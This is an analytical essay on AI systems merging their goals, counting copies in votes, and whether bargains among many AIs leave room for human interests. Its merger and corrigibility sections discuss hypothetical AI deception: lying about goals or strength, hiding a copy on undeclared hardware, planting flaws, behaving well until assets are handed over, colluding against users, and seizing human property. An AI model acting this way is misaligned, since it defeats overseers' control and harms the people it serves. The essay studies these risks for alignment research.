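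The proof treats the joint system as uncertain about which of two imaginary worlds it is in. In one, Alice's beliefs are correct and only her utility matters, and in the other, the same is true of Bob. The starting weights are the initial probabilities of the two worlds, and each observation changes them by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, no observation favours either world and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

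This approach also solves the problem of the safe. The joint system tries both combinations and gives the contents to the party whose guess was right. Each party expects 2.7, the same as it would alone, so neither has a reason to refuse the merger.

Small differences in prediction can make the weights very unequal over time. Suppose A gives each observation a probability of 0.6 and B gives it 0.5. Starting from equal weights, A has 86% of the weight after ten observations and 99.6% after thirty. A merger of equals can therefore end with one party in almost complete control, even if neither cared about what they were predicting.

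A more capable system will often make better predictions, but it gains weight in this way only if the other party trusts its own predictions too much. If B knew that A was the better forecaster, B would adopt A's predictions and the weights wouldn't change. Critch's theorem assumes that the parties already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch suggests that when one party has seen something the other hasn't, the less informed party might give up some weight in exchange for the information.

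Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the idea on a small grid with two goals. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that the agent's moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that moves failed 20% of the time. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Eight successes in a row had a probability of about 17% under the second party's beliefs and 100% under the first's, so the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's had grown about sixfold.

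In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero, and no later observation could restore it. A party to such a merger should therefore avoid giving anything a probability of zero.

#### Would the loser still consent?

Bob agreed to the robot's policy because he expected 27 from it. Once the cake turns out to be red, he gets nothing and would much rather have half. Critch and Russell think contracts with built-in bets could make negotiations more successful, but only if the parties are still willing to honor them after the bets are settled.

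Desai and colleagues estimated the reward that the losing party would expect at each step by running 100 simulations from that point, assuming its beliefs were true. When the agent ended up at goal 1, the second party's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. When the first move failed, the first party's expected reward collapsed immediately. In both cases, the loser would have had a reason to end the cooperation if it could.

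Under Dai's proposal the loser can't do this, because it has already handed over its assets. People or firms that share a system usually keep more control, since they can stop paying for it or go to court. But they can still bet for smaller stakes. Suppose Alice or Bob can cancel the division after seeing the cake's colour, leaving each with a utility of 10. The robot then has to offer the loser at least 10. It can toss a coin to decide whether the winner gets the whole cake or the two split it, as long as neither can cancel after the toss. The winner then expects 25 and the loser 10. Before seeing the cake, each expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, less than 27 but more than the 20 from always splitting it.

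An AI system could also honour such bets without being forced to, if it always followed the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Nobody knows whether advanced systems would reason this way.

### Could real AI systems do this?

Current AI systems don't contain a list of outcomes with a number next to each. If a language model has goals, they are spread through its network and nobody can read them off. The earlier evidence that its choices fit a utility function doesn't change that. Supporters can reply that a merger doesn't need an explicit formula. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention methods that train a separate reward model for each of several human values, then combine the rewards with weights that depend on the context. A and B could similarly train a successor on a mixture of their goals. But a system trained on a reward doesn't necessarily adopt that reward as its goal,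 so this reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

Another reply is that systems with cleanly separable goals would outcompete the rest because they could merge and cooperate better. That would be true only if merging had large advantages over trade and building systems this way didn't make them much less capable.

A system could also lie about its goals, but this is risky because the successor would pursue whatever the system claimed to want. A system that wants staples but says it wants pins would get pins. Lying about its strength is more tempting, because a system could get a higher weight by exaggerating what it would have without a merger. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* lists this as an unsolved problem. In a series of trades, the other side can demand better terms once it discovers the lie, but after a merger, the successor keeps the weights it was built with.

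A system could also hide a copy of itself on undeclared hardware. Without much hardware, the copy could do little against a successor with both parties' combined resources, but it could wait for an opportunity or sell what it knows to a rival.

Dai's claim that one check during construction is enough seems most plausible for a program that A and B write line by line. If the successor is a trained neural network, they can watch every step of its training and still not know what goals it has learned. The more capable party might also plant a flaw that the other can't find. Transferring assets gradually may not protect them, because a successor with a hidden goal could behave well until it had received everything. A weaker system therefore has good reason to prefer trade, which lets it keep its own assets.

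### The philosophical case against aggregation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against aligning AI with the aggregate preferences of humanity. Much of their argument is about systems that serve people, but parts of it apply to mergers between AI systems with their own goals.

They object that people often can't rank two very different options, and that nobody has a neutral scale for comparing one person's utility with another's. Missing rankings are a bigger problem for a merger than missing utility comparisons, because the parties can bargain over the weights without comparing utilities. If a system has no preference between two options but doesn't regard them as equally good, no utility function can represent its preferences and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agents don't need a complete ranking, and that developers could deliberately build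 AI systems without one.

A practical objection is that a single system would face the same difficulties as a central planner. It would have to infer a huge number of preferences and coordinate production for everyone, while markets can sometimes do the same work with exponentially less computation. A merged AI system could avoid some of this by running many copies that make local decisions, perhaps using internal prices. The copies would have no reason to cheat each other because they would share a goal, but they would still have to exchange information.

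Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider an impartially benevolent AI politically infeasible, because building one would go against the incentives of every developer that realistically could. This objection is strong against a system meant to serve all of humanity equally, but much weaker against a merger between two firms' systems, since each firm can bargain for terms that benefit it.

Their alternative is many AI systems, each following norms that the people it affects have negotiated for its role. People can agree that self-driving cars must obey the rules of the road without agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. If two parties can't agree on a shared system, each can run its own. They then lose only the gains from cooperating, as long as their systems don't do much harm to others. But Critch and Russell worry about nations that fail to agree on a joint system and then race to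 build military AI, which leaves each less time to make its own system safe.

### Correctable systems as merger partners

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai points out a conflict between merging and human control. A corrigible AI system lets people shut it down or change how it works, and doesn't build successors to get around this. Dai argues that such a system seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that is corrigible in a different way.

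Suppose A is corrigible and B is not. If their successor lets A's developer change it, B's share depends on what that developer decides later. If the successor doesn't allow this, A has helped build something that its developer can't correct. Even if both systems are corrigible, they may answer to different developers, and those developers would have to agree on who can shut the successor down.

A merger may still be possible, because B could accept the risk for a large enough gain. If B has 10 units of computing power alone and would get 40 from a merger, it can tolerate up to a 75% chance that A's developer will intervene and leave it with nothing. But B would do better to trade, because it would still have its own 10 units if A's developer ended the arrangement. A developer's ability to intervene is therefore a much bigger obstacle to merging than to trading.

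Dai concludes that safety methods meant to keep an AI system competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other systems. Otherwise, systems that nobody can correct could merge and gain an advantage over corrigible systems, which people can correct. The size of that advantage would depend on how much more efficient merging is than trade. If no AI system can verify a successor's goals, corrigible systems lose little by being unable to merge. If verification becomes easy, enforceable contracts may give them most of the same benefits. They would be at the greatest disadvantage if AI systems could verify new successors but not contracts between existing systems, which is roughly the situation Dai described in 2008.

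## How should copies of the same AI system be counted?

Copying, unlike merging, appears to increase the number of parties. Suppose three AI systems, A, B and C, have one vote each and decide by simple majority. If A makes two copies of itself and each copy gets a vote, A and its copies hold 3 of the 5 votes. The copies have the same preferences as A, so A has gained control without convincing anyone. B and C can respond by copying themselves, and control then goes to whoever can run the most copies.

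A race of this kind can use up most of what the parties are competing for. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, describe a reward of 10 that participants share in proportion to the number of identities they register, at a cost of 0.1 per identity. Against three other identities, a player earns 2.4 with one identity, 3.8 with two, and at most about 6.8, with 14. But if four players all reason this way, they end up with about 19 identities each and earn 0.6 each, when they could have earned 2.4 each by registering once.

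### Sharing one vote among copies

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses the problem for digital minds that might have moral status. A human population takes generations to multiply, but software can multiply as fast as somebody can supply the hardware. If every copy had the same right to vote as a human, copies that formed a large majority would be entitled to political control, including over taxes and property. Equal payments under a universal basic income could also fall below what a human needs to live as the number of copies grew rapidly.

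Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would do if humans could duplicate themselves. They expect that constitutions would change so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most clones. For example, people who made duplicates might have to share their own vote with them. If one of three voters made eight duplicates, each of the nine copies would have a ninth of a vote, and together they would still have one vote out of three. For reproduction more generally, Shulman and Bostrom mention a quota of permits, or a bond large enough to meet the offspring's needs.

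Their test is whether the same restriction would be acceptable for humans with the same abilities. They also consider the principle that a being's moral status doesn't depend on how it came into existence. They leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. An agent that buys paper for a firm raises none of these moral questions, but its owner could still use copies of it to gain votes.

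In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion about copied human minds, one commenter also proposes dividing the vote among copies, and notes that the political balance would then change only when somebody changed their mind. Another suggests making copies wait to vote until they have had time to diverge from the original, as children wait until they are 18. One reply is that copies could be designed not to diverge. A waiting period would at least prevent someone from multiplying just before an election and merging the copies afterwards.

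Dividing A's vote among its copies works even if the copies never diverge, but someone has to know which copies came from A. A has an incentive to hide this, because it would get more votes if its copies were counted as unrelated systems.

### Voting rules that make extra identities useless

If nobody can check identities, the voting rule could remove the incentive to copy. A rule is false-name-proof if no voter gains by casting additional votes under other names. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) worked out which rules, including those that use chance, have this property while also treating all voters alike, treating all options alike and never making a voter better off by staying away.

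Suppose there are only two options, x and y, and each has at least one vote. Another vote for x can't raise x's chance of winning, or a supporter of x would gain by voting twice. It can't lower x's chance either, or a supporter of x would do better not to vote. So x has the same chance with one vote as with a thousand, and so does y. Since the rule treats the options alike, each must have a 50% chance, even when the vote is 999 to 1.

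With more than two options, the rule draws two at random. If all the voters prefer the same one of the two, that option wins, and otherwise a coin toss decides. The rule may also ignore the votes with some fixed probability and pick any option at random. Even an option that every voter ranks first can lose, because the rule may not draw it. With three options, such a favourite wins at most two thirds of the time. No rule that meets Conitzer's conditions responds more to the votes, and few parties would accept this one for an important decision.

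Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, point out that such results assume extra votes cost nothing. Suppose an extra vote costs 1 and winning is worth 100. A rule could then give x a 50% chance of winning, plus one percentage point for each vote by which it leads. An extra vote would be worth at most 1, so nobody would gain by casting one. x would be certain to win with a lead of 50 votes, but would have only a 51% chance if the vote were 2 to 1 in its favor.

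According to Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, the best rule that Wagman and Conitzer found for two options almost always chooses the majority's favourite when the electorate is large. The rule would help much less when a few AI systems are deciding about something valuable. Registering one more copy might cost only a few cents, so each vote could have only a minute effect on the result if extra copies are not to be worth registering.

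### Copies of options

Independence of clones is a different property, which concerns copies of the options rather than copies of the voters. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues trace it to T. N. Tideman in 1987 in their paper *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022). A group of options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether some member of its group wins, or which option wins if none of them does.

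Similar candidates hurt each other when the candidate with the most votes wins. Berker and colleagues give the example of Oregon's 1934 election for governor. Peter Zimmerman lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. Zimmerman got 95,519 votes and Dunne got 86,923, so the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677.

Under the Borda count, adding similar options can make a losing option win. Suppose 55 of 100 votes rank x above y and 45 rank y above x. If y's supporters add y′, a version of y that everybody finds slightly worse, the 55 votes become x, y, y′ and the other 45 become y, y′, x. Now y beats x by 145 points to 110. An AI system can easily draft a hundred versions of a plan, so the Borda count would be a poor choice for a population of AI systems.

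Instant-runoff voting is independent of clones, but it doesn't stop A from winning with 9 of 11 votes. Conitzer's rule has the opposite weakness. If all voters prefer x to y and the rule never ignores the votes, x is certain to win. If somebody adds y′, a copy of y, x's chance of winning falls to two thirds, because the rule may draw y and y′. A rule that protects against copied voters therefore need not protect against copied proposals, or vice versa.

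### Extra votes for the status quo

Computer scientists call fake or duplicate participants Sybils. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) assumes that some Sybils will vote and proposes adding virtual votes for the status quo to limit the damage.

Suppose seven genuine voters and three Sybils all vote on a proposed change, and three virtual votes are added for the status quo. If the Sybils vote for the change, the virtual votes cancel them out, so it passes only if most genuine voters want it. If the Sybils vote against the change, it faces six opposing votes, and the seven genuine voters can still pass it if they all agree. With full turnout, this method works as long as Sybils make up less than a third of the voters. A's eight extra copies far exceed that limit. Canceling them out would take eight virtual votes, and the three original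 systems could then face 16 votes against any change.

Meir and colleagues use "safety" to mean protection from unwanted change and "liveness" to mean the ability of genuine voters to bring about change. A supermajority requirement also increases safety but reduces liveness. If a change needs more than 90% of the votes, two Sybils can block it until at least 19 genuine voters support it. The problem gets worse when genuine voters abstain, and Meir and colleagues prove that no rule can achieve a better trade-off than virtual votes if any genuine voter may abstain.

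To choose the number of virtual votes for the status quo, the organisers need an upper bound on the number of Sybils, which is hard to set if copying is easy. The method also favours whoever benefits from the current arrangement. If A already has most of the computing power, these votes help it keep that power.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

Parties can get less from bargaining when they are counted as one. Suppose A, B and C must all agree on how to divide 100 units, and each gets nothing if they don't. With linear utilities, the symmetric Nash solution gives each a third. If B and C bargain as one party, the same solution gives them half, or 25 units each instead of 33⅓. This happens because B and C now have one veto instead of two, and the symmetric solution gives them a share for only one. John Harsanyi described this effect, the joint-bargaining paradox, in 1977.

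Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, find that joining doesn't help the parties who join when every agreement requires everyone, but can help when some parties can achieve something without the rest. If B and C could run 80 units together without A, their joint fallback would be 80 and they would get 90 between them.

The paradox in reverse gives a system a reason to split if the other side accepts its copies as separate parties. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) describes a family of solutions that covers both ways of counting. A group with c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α, for a fixed α. The table shows what a group gets when it bargains with a single party over a fixed total, again with linear utilities and no fallbacks.

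| Members of the group | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| 9 | 50% | 75% | 90% |

If α is 0, A gains nothing by copying itself, but B and C lose by joining. If α is 1, B and C can join without loss, but A gets 90% with nine copies. Values in between have both problems. A formula that depends only on the number of members can't treat both cases properly, because two separate parties and two copies count the same.

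The paradox also depends on what joining involves. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* gives an example in which two cautious parties value money at its square root and a third party values it linearly. The cautious parties get half the money if they bargain separately, but only a third if one player represents them both. But if they sign a contract about dividing their winnings that makes one of them bargain as if it weren't cautious, they get two thirds between them, though one of them may not benefit. AI systems that can commit to such contracts could join forces without giving up their separate vetoes.

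### When copies agree about facts

Copies cause a different problem when people use several AI agents to find out what is true, rather than to vote on preferences. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information to the reports already received. One example is a report in which a copy repeats another copy's conclusion, even in different words.

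When agents agree, their reports alone can't show whether they judged independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two agents, each right 70% of the time, both say it is true. The claim has a 70% chance of being true if the second agent copied the first, but about an 84.5% chance if they judged independently. Any single estimate based only on the reports must therefore be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of these cases.

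Bara tested the effect with a small language model that estimated the revenue of fictional companies from short memos. A program combined the estimates into a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained it 94.0% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, that rate fell to 26.3%, because the program treated the estimates as independent and made the range far too narrow. With 16 estimates, each from a different memo, the rate was 92.7%.

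The copies also tended to misread a memo in the same way. Bara gives a formula, based on simplifying assumptions, for how many independent reports a set of correlated reports is worth. The experiment implies a correlation of about 0.81, so nine reports from copies reading the same memo are worth 9 / (1 + 0.81 × 8), or about 1.2 independent reports. A thousand such reports would also be worth about 1.2.

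Looking for similar wording doesn't solve the problem. Bara tested a program that estimated how many separate sources a set of reports had by grouping those with similar explanations. Changing only the style of the explanations shifted the estimate by 1.4 sources on average, while changing the real number of sources from one to four had almost no effect. The experiment used one small model and one artificial task, and the difference in style was deliberately strong, so other detection methods might do better. Still, an aggregator would be safer with a record of what each agent read and which model it ran on, although agents that want more influence have a reason to falsify it.

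How to count copies depends on whether the count is of parties or of evidence. Two agents that run on the same model but represent rival firms still count as two parties in a vote. But if both read the same document and agree on what it says, their agreement is little more than one piece of evidence.

### Owners, models or computing power

There are several things to count in a vote about what to do. Suppose three firms share a cluster. North runs nine copies of a model on 60 units of computing power, South runs one copy of the same model on 10 units, and West runs one copy of an unrelated model on 30 units. A model lineage here means a model and all the versions derived from it.

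| What gets a vote | North | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Each principal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each model lineage, shared equally among its users | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Each unit of computing power | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Giving each principal one vote suits agents that act for people or firms, because those agents pursue their principal's goals. A firm then gains nothing by running extra copies or switching models. It could still register eight subsidiaries and claim a vote for each, so whoever runs the vote would have to find out who owns each one. That is often difficult, but courts and tax authorities have some experience with it.

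One vote per lineage makes little sense for these firms, since North and South may be competitors. It fits better if the AI systems have goals of their own from training. But a developer could train a thousand slightly different versions of a model and claim that each is a new lineage. The organisers could require a minimum difference between versions, but a commenter in *Ideas wanted* expects such a threshold to be easy to get around. Two versions can also differ in many ways and still share the goal that matters for the vote.

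If votes are proportional to computing power, copying is pointless, because North has 60 votes whether it runs one copy or a thousand. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show the same result for a broad class of games in which players share a total in proportion to what they put in. No one has to decide which copies are distinct, although someone still has to measure the hardware. But North's 60 votes are a majority, so it can decide everything. Shulman and Bostrom warn that weights based on bargaining power come close to "might makes right", and much the same objection applies to weights based on hardware.

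A compromise between equal and proportional votes brings back the incentive to split. Suppose each party's votes are the square root of its computing power. Parties with 64, 25 and 9 units then have 8, 5 and 3 votes, so the largest has half. If it poses as four parties with 16 units each, it has 16 of 24 votes. In general, if a party's votes depend only on its own resources, only proportional votes reward neither splitting nor joining. A more equal rule needs a way to verify which parties are distinct.

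Even proportional rules may not be safe if copies can commit to act independently. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna's vulnerable cases include a market in which sellers choose how much to produce. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 1 minus total output. Two sellers earn 1/9 each. If one splits into two sellers that compete with each other as well as with the rival, all three earn 1/16 each. The seller that split now earns 1/8 in total, up from 1/9, while its rival's profit has fallen to 1/16.

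One vote per principal is probably the best of these options for agents that act for principals, since it follows the interests at stake and the law can help with verification. No comparable register exists for systems with their own goals. Inspectors could recognise two identical sets of weights, but they can't yet reliably tell whether two different models have the same goal. Until they can, equal votes among such systems would be easy to exploit, and those with the most hardware would have a good argument for refusing them.

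## Would a bargain among many AI systems leave room for human interests?

A bargain among many AI systems might leave room for human interests, but mostly if people keep some power of their own, such as a choice between AI systems or property that the systems respect. People who have no power probably gain little from there being many AI systems instead of one. A small share of a very large economy could still be worth a lot to people, though that depends on how quickly more wealth would stop making them much better off.

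### Competition between biased advisers

The most hopeful argument is about people who rely on AI systems but can't fully trust any of them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions, competition between misaligned systems serves such a user almost as well as one perfectly aligned system would.

The main condition is that some weighted average of the systems' utility functions, plus a constant, must be within a small error ε of the user's own utility, whatever the user does and whatever the facts of the case. The user doesn't have to know the weights. For example, a doctor might consult several medical models, each owned by a different drug company. Each model's utility function favours better treatments but also its owner's drugs. Since each drug has only one maker, these biases cancel out in the average, provided all the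 relevant companies take part.

In the basic game, each provider first fixes a policy for how its model will respond in any conversation, as a developer does by training and releasing a model. The models have evidence that the user lacks. The user learns the policies, decides how to question the models, talks to each one privately, and then acts. The providers care about what the user does, regardless of which model's advice led to it.

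Collina and colleagues give an example in which a judge has two advisers with opposite biases.

| Decision | Judge's utility | Prosecution adviser's utility | Defence adviser's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict a guilty defendant | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Acquit a guilty defendant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Convict an innocent defendant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquit an innocent defendant | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The judge's utility is always the sum of the advisers' utilities. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, so without advice the judge would convict everyone. Suppose each adviser acts as if it were the only one. The prosecution adviser then has no reason to reveal anything. The defence adviser calls all the innocent defendants innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. A defendant it calls innocent is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits when the odds are even. The judge's average utility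 is 5/3, compared with 2 for always deciding correctly.

But these policies are not an equilibrium. The prosecution adviser averages 2/3, because the judge acquits half of the guilty. If it told the truth about every defendant, the judge would convict all of the guilty and the adviser would average 4/3.

The general proof works the same way. If the user does worse than with an honest adviser, the weighted average of the systems' utilities is also lower, so at least one system would gain by becoming honest. The error ε can enter this comparison twice, once for each outcome, so in equilibrium the user loses at most 2ε.

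This version of the proof requires honest advice to have the same effect whoever gives it, which is the case if a single honest adviser could show the user the best action. The requirement is unnecessary if the user tests all the models first and then deals only with the best one, as a firm might when choosing a supplier. Collina and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for a user who doesn't always choose the best action.

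#### Shared biases

If developers all aim for the user's utility and their errors are random, the errors tend to cancel out. For a decision with ten options and ten possible states of the world, a formula in the paper implies that 415 systems are enough to reduce ε to 0.1 with 95% probability, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. A well-chosen weighted average may need far fewer. But the formula assumes that the systems' errors are independent and average zero.

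Averaging doesn't cancel a bias that all the systems share. Suppose every medical model overrates drugs by 0.2 compared with surgery. Every weighted average of the models then overrates drugs by 0.2 too. The best constant splits this error evenly between the two treatments, so ε is 0.1 and the theorem allows the doctor to lose up to 0.2. The doctor could lose nearly that much by prescribing a drug to a patient who needed surgery.

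Collina and colleagues tested how well mixtures of models match a user. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini rated the morality of 1,000 actions, and its answers to one prompt stood in for the user's values. The "misaligned" systems were the same model with 100 rephrased versions of that prompt. The best weighted average had an error about 52% lower than that of the best single version. In another test, the target was people's average ratings of films, and the best weighted average cut the error by about 71%. (These are mean squared errors, whereas the theorem uses the largest error in any case.)

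The simple average did poorly in both tests, and on the films it did worse than the best single version. Independent errors should have cancelled out in an average of 100 versions, so the versions probably shared errors. The shared errors may matter less than they seem to, since a constant difference in ratings counts as an error here but is harmless in the theory. The versions also came from a single model, and models from different developers might share fewer errors. In a third test, on opinion surveys, mixtures of up to nine language models matched individual people's answers better than the best single model did.

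The researchers also computed equilibria for small markets of up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and adding a second adviser usually helped considerably. But these advisers were tables of utilities, and each could send only one message, so the experiments don't show whether real AI systems would compete in this way.

#### Collusion and dominance

The theorem rules out only deals that one system could improve on by acting alone. If both court advisers agree to say nothing, the judge convicts everyone and again averages 5/3. Compared with honesty, the prosecution adviser gains 1/3 and the defence adviser loses 2/3. Both could still gain overall if the prosecution adviser can do a favour in return that lowers the prosecution's payoff by less than 1/3 and raises the defence's by more than 2/3. Two systems that meet in many markets may well find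 such favours. A larger group of colluding systems would have to include everyone who could gain by telling the truth.

Even a system with a small market share can protect the user if it has the same evidence as its rivals and the user listens to it. The theorem assumes that all the systems have the same evidence, so it doesn't apply if a dominant system has evidence that its rivals lack. If the defence adviser can't see the evidence, the prosecution adviser can stay silent and get its convictions.

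Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume users draw the right conclusions from what they hear and AI systems find the equilibrium of a very complex game. In their model, the systems also influence the world only through the user's decision. That fits systems that give advice, but a system with its own goals might be able to act without the user's permission.

### Would AI systems need the same law as people?

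People can choose between AI systems only as long as the systems let them. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that a shared law could protect people even from much more capable systems with different values.

Hanson compares this situation to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they care less about the residents' values than about whether the residents respect property. AI systems would need some law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law covers people, he expects that human "retirement income" would buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

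This argument holds only if AI systems have a reason not to make an exception for people. Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, offers one in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He says the other 49 American states could change the constitution and take everything Alaskans own, which he puts at about a trillion dollars. They don't, he argues, because everyone else would then fear being next and have less reason to work and invest. Similarly, if the strongest AI systems took human property, the weaker ones would worry about their own.

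Even a small fear of losing everything could be enough to deter AI systems from seizing what people own. Suppose people own 1% of everything, and the AI systems consider seizing it and dividing it in proportion to what each already has. Each system would become about 1% richer. With linear utilities, the seizure is a bad deal for any system that thinks it would raise its own risk of losing everything by more than one percentage point. A larger human share would be more tempting to steal. If people owned 30%, the added risk would have to exceed 30 points to make the seizure a bad deal.

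Filan objects that AI systems could draw a line between those who do useful work and those who don't. A weaker system that still does useful work would then have nothing to fear. Assadi replies that such a system will also become obsolete one day, and will then be in the same position as people, with property but nothing to contribute. Filan points out that this reply works if AI progress continues and systems expect newer ones to overtake them. It is weaker if old systems can upgrade themselves. Assadi asks why people couldn't be upgraded as well, but Filan thinks this may be much harder, partly because brains are harder to inspect than AI systems.

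AI systems may also have a simpler reason to keep people around for a while, which is that they still want to hire them. Peter Salib, in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), proposes giving sufficiently capable AI systems a small set of private-law rights. According to Assadi, this proposal, which Salib developed with Goldstein, assumes that AI systems still want to hire people, for instance to maintain data centres. Assadi's own argument is meant to work even when people have no labour worth buying.

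In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai replies to Hanson that AI systems might not need law at all. If they can merge their goals into one successor, they have no reason to keep the peace among themselves by law, much less by the same law that protects people. Dai concludes that trying to preserve today's legal institutions would then probably be futile. The reply also applies to Assadi's argument, since a complete merger leaves no weaker system to fear being next.

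Dai's reply is weaker if AI systems can't verify a successor's goals, since they would then still need courts and contracts. But they may be able to do without human law even if they don't merge. If they can inspect each other well enough to enforce a pact among themselves, they could agree to respect only the property of those who can be inspected, which would exclude people.

A merger also doesn't have to be bad for people. One of the merging systems could insist on protecting human property, because it cares about people or answers to them. It would need enough bargaining power to get that protection into the successor's goals.

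### What is a small share worth?

Shulman and Bostrom consider how to divide resources between people and digital minds that get far more well-being from each unit. The options include giving everything to people, giving everything to the digital minds, or giving the digital minds 99.99% and people 0.01%. Judged by total well-being, the third option is about 99.99% as good as giving everything to the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that for people, it may be more than 90% as desirable as having everything, because digital minds could make the economy many orders of magnitude larger than it is today.

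*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain how they get from a large economy to the 90% figure. Presumably they have diminishing returns in mind, but the result then depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose the economy grows to a million times its present size, so 0.01% of it is 100 times what people have now. In the table, x is people's resources as a multiple of today's. The second column compares people's gain from 0.01% of the economy with their gain from all of it.

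| Utility function | Gain from 0.01%, relative to gain from everything |
|---|---|
| x | 0.01% |
| Square root of x | 0.9% |
| Logarithm of x | 33% |
| 1 − 1/x | 99% |

With logarithmic utility, the economy would have to grow to 10^40 times its current size before 0.01% of it was worth 90% as much as the whole. The claim is much more plausible for people who mainly want long, safe and comfortable lives, since their utility might level off as in the last row. It is false for anyone who wants as many flourishing beings as possible, because each additional galaxy matters as much to them as the first. Dai similarly objects to Hanson's picture of retirement because, even if many people survive, most of what the universe could have been used for may be lost.

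People's wants might also grow with technology. The same critique points out that Bostrom had earlier suggested in "Astronomical Waste" that a richer world might invent new, resource-intensive ways of reaching very high well-being. His earlier and later claims are both tentative, so they don't contradict each other, but more such inventions would make a tiny share less valuable.

How much a share can buy also depends on what the AI systems want. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that modest savings today and secure property rights tomorrow could ensure that many of one's descendants survive among richer neighbours. Sea views will be harder for those descendants to afford if their neighbours want them too than if the neighbours prefer mountains. AI systems with values slightly different from ours could therefore drive up the price of what we want more than systems with very different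 values.

Some bargains would give people a fixed amount of resources instead of a share of the total. In the earlier example where only A had linear utility, maximising a weighted sum gave B 0.6 units out of 100. If the cluster grew to a million units, B would still get 0.6 units, and A would get nearly everything else. People in B's position would gain nothing from growth. A proportional rule would give them the same percentage of the larger total.

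Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which both people and digital minds do well than to keep either side from later violating the other's interests. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve an arrangement protecting both sides and would design their successors to want the same. This would give people powerful allies, but it raises the question of whether it is acceptable to engineer minds to consent. It would also have to work the first time, since a majority with the wrong values could abolish the arrangement.

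### People without any power

Suppose people have no property that AI systems respect and no say in what the systems do. It is then hard to say why they would do better under several competing AI systems than under one, though many would expect to. If one system would turn the universe into paperclips, adding systems that want staples and thumbtacks doesn't leave any more room for people. Adding systems does raise the chance that one of them has values close to ours. But people would then benefit because that system holds a share of the power, and the same share would benefit them just as much if the system had only one rival.

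The result about biased advisers doesn't help here, because it relies on a human who makes the final decision. Suppose the two court advisers decide cases themselves by maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. With equal weights, they decide exactly as the judge would. If the prosecution adviser has more than two thirds of the weight, they convict everyone. So even when some weighting of the systems' goals matches human values perfectly, the systems will use the weighting that reflects their power.

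Competition might still help if it kept systems from pushing their goals to extremes. Two slightly different sets of values often lead to similar actions in ordinary situations and diverge only when a system pursues one of them with great power. A system with a slightly wrong idea of honesty might be tolerable if others held it in check. But if the systems settle their conflicts by dividing the universe, each can push its goal as far as it likes within its own part. Nobody has given a convincing account of why competition would prevent this.

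### How many powerholders would be best?

If many parties hold power, a few of them may have unusually good values, and those few can trade with the rest. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses this idea to estimate that about 10,000 to a million powerholders would be best for the future, assuming they differ from each other as much as randomly chosen living humans do.

The first model has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to use as much of the universe as possible for what is truly valuable, and the model assumes that this value grows in proportion to the resources used. "Rivals" want just as much of the universe for something incompatible. "Easygoers" care mainly about their own galaxy and its neighbours. If space is auctioned, the easygoers bid up prices nearby, and the bodhisattvas and rivals can buy distant galaxies cheaply. The future's value is the bodhisattvas'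 share of the resources that they and the rivals buy.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The expected value is half the chance that the powerholders include at least one bodhisattva or rival. With 100 powerholders, it is about 1% of the maximum. It rises to about 9% with 1,000 and 43% with 10,000, and levels off at 50%. Forethought's estimate of how common bodhisattvas are ranges from one in four to one in a million, so the expected value could level off with far fewer powerholders or far more.

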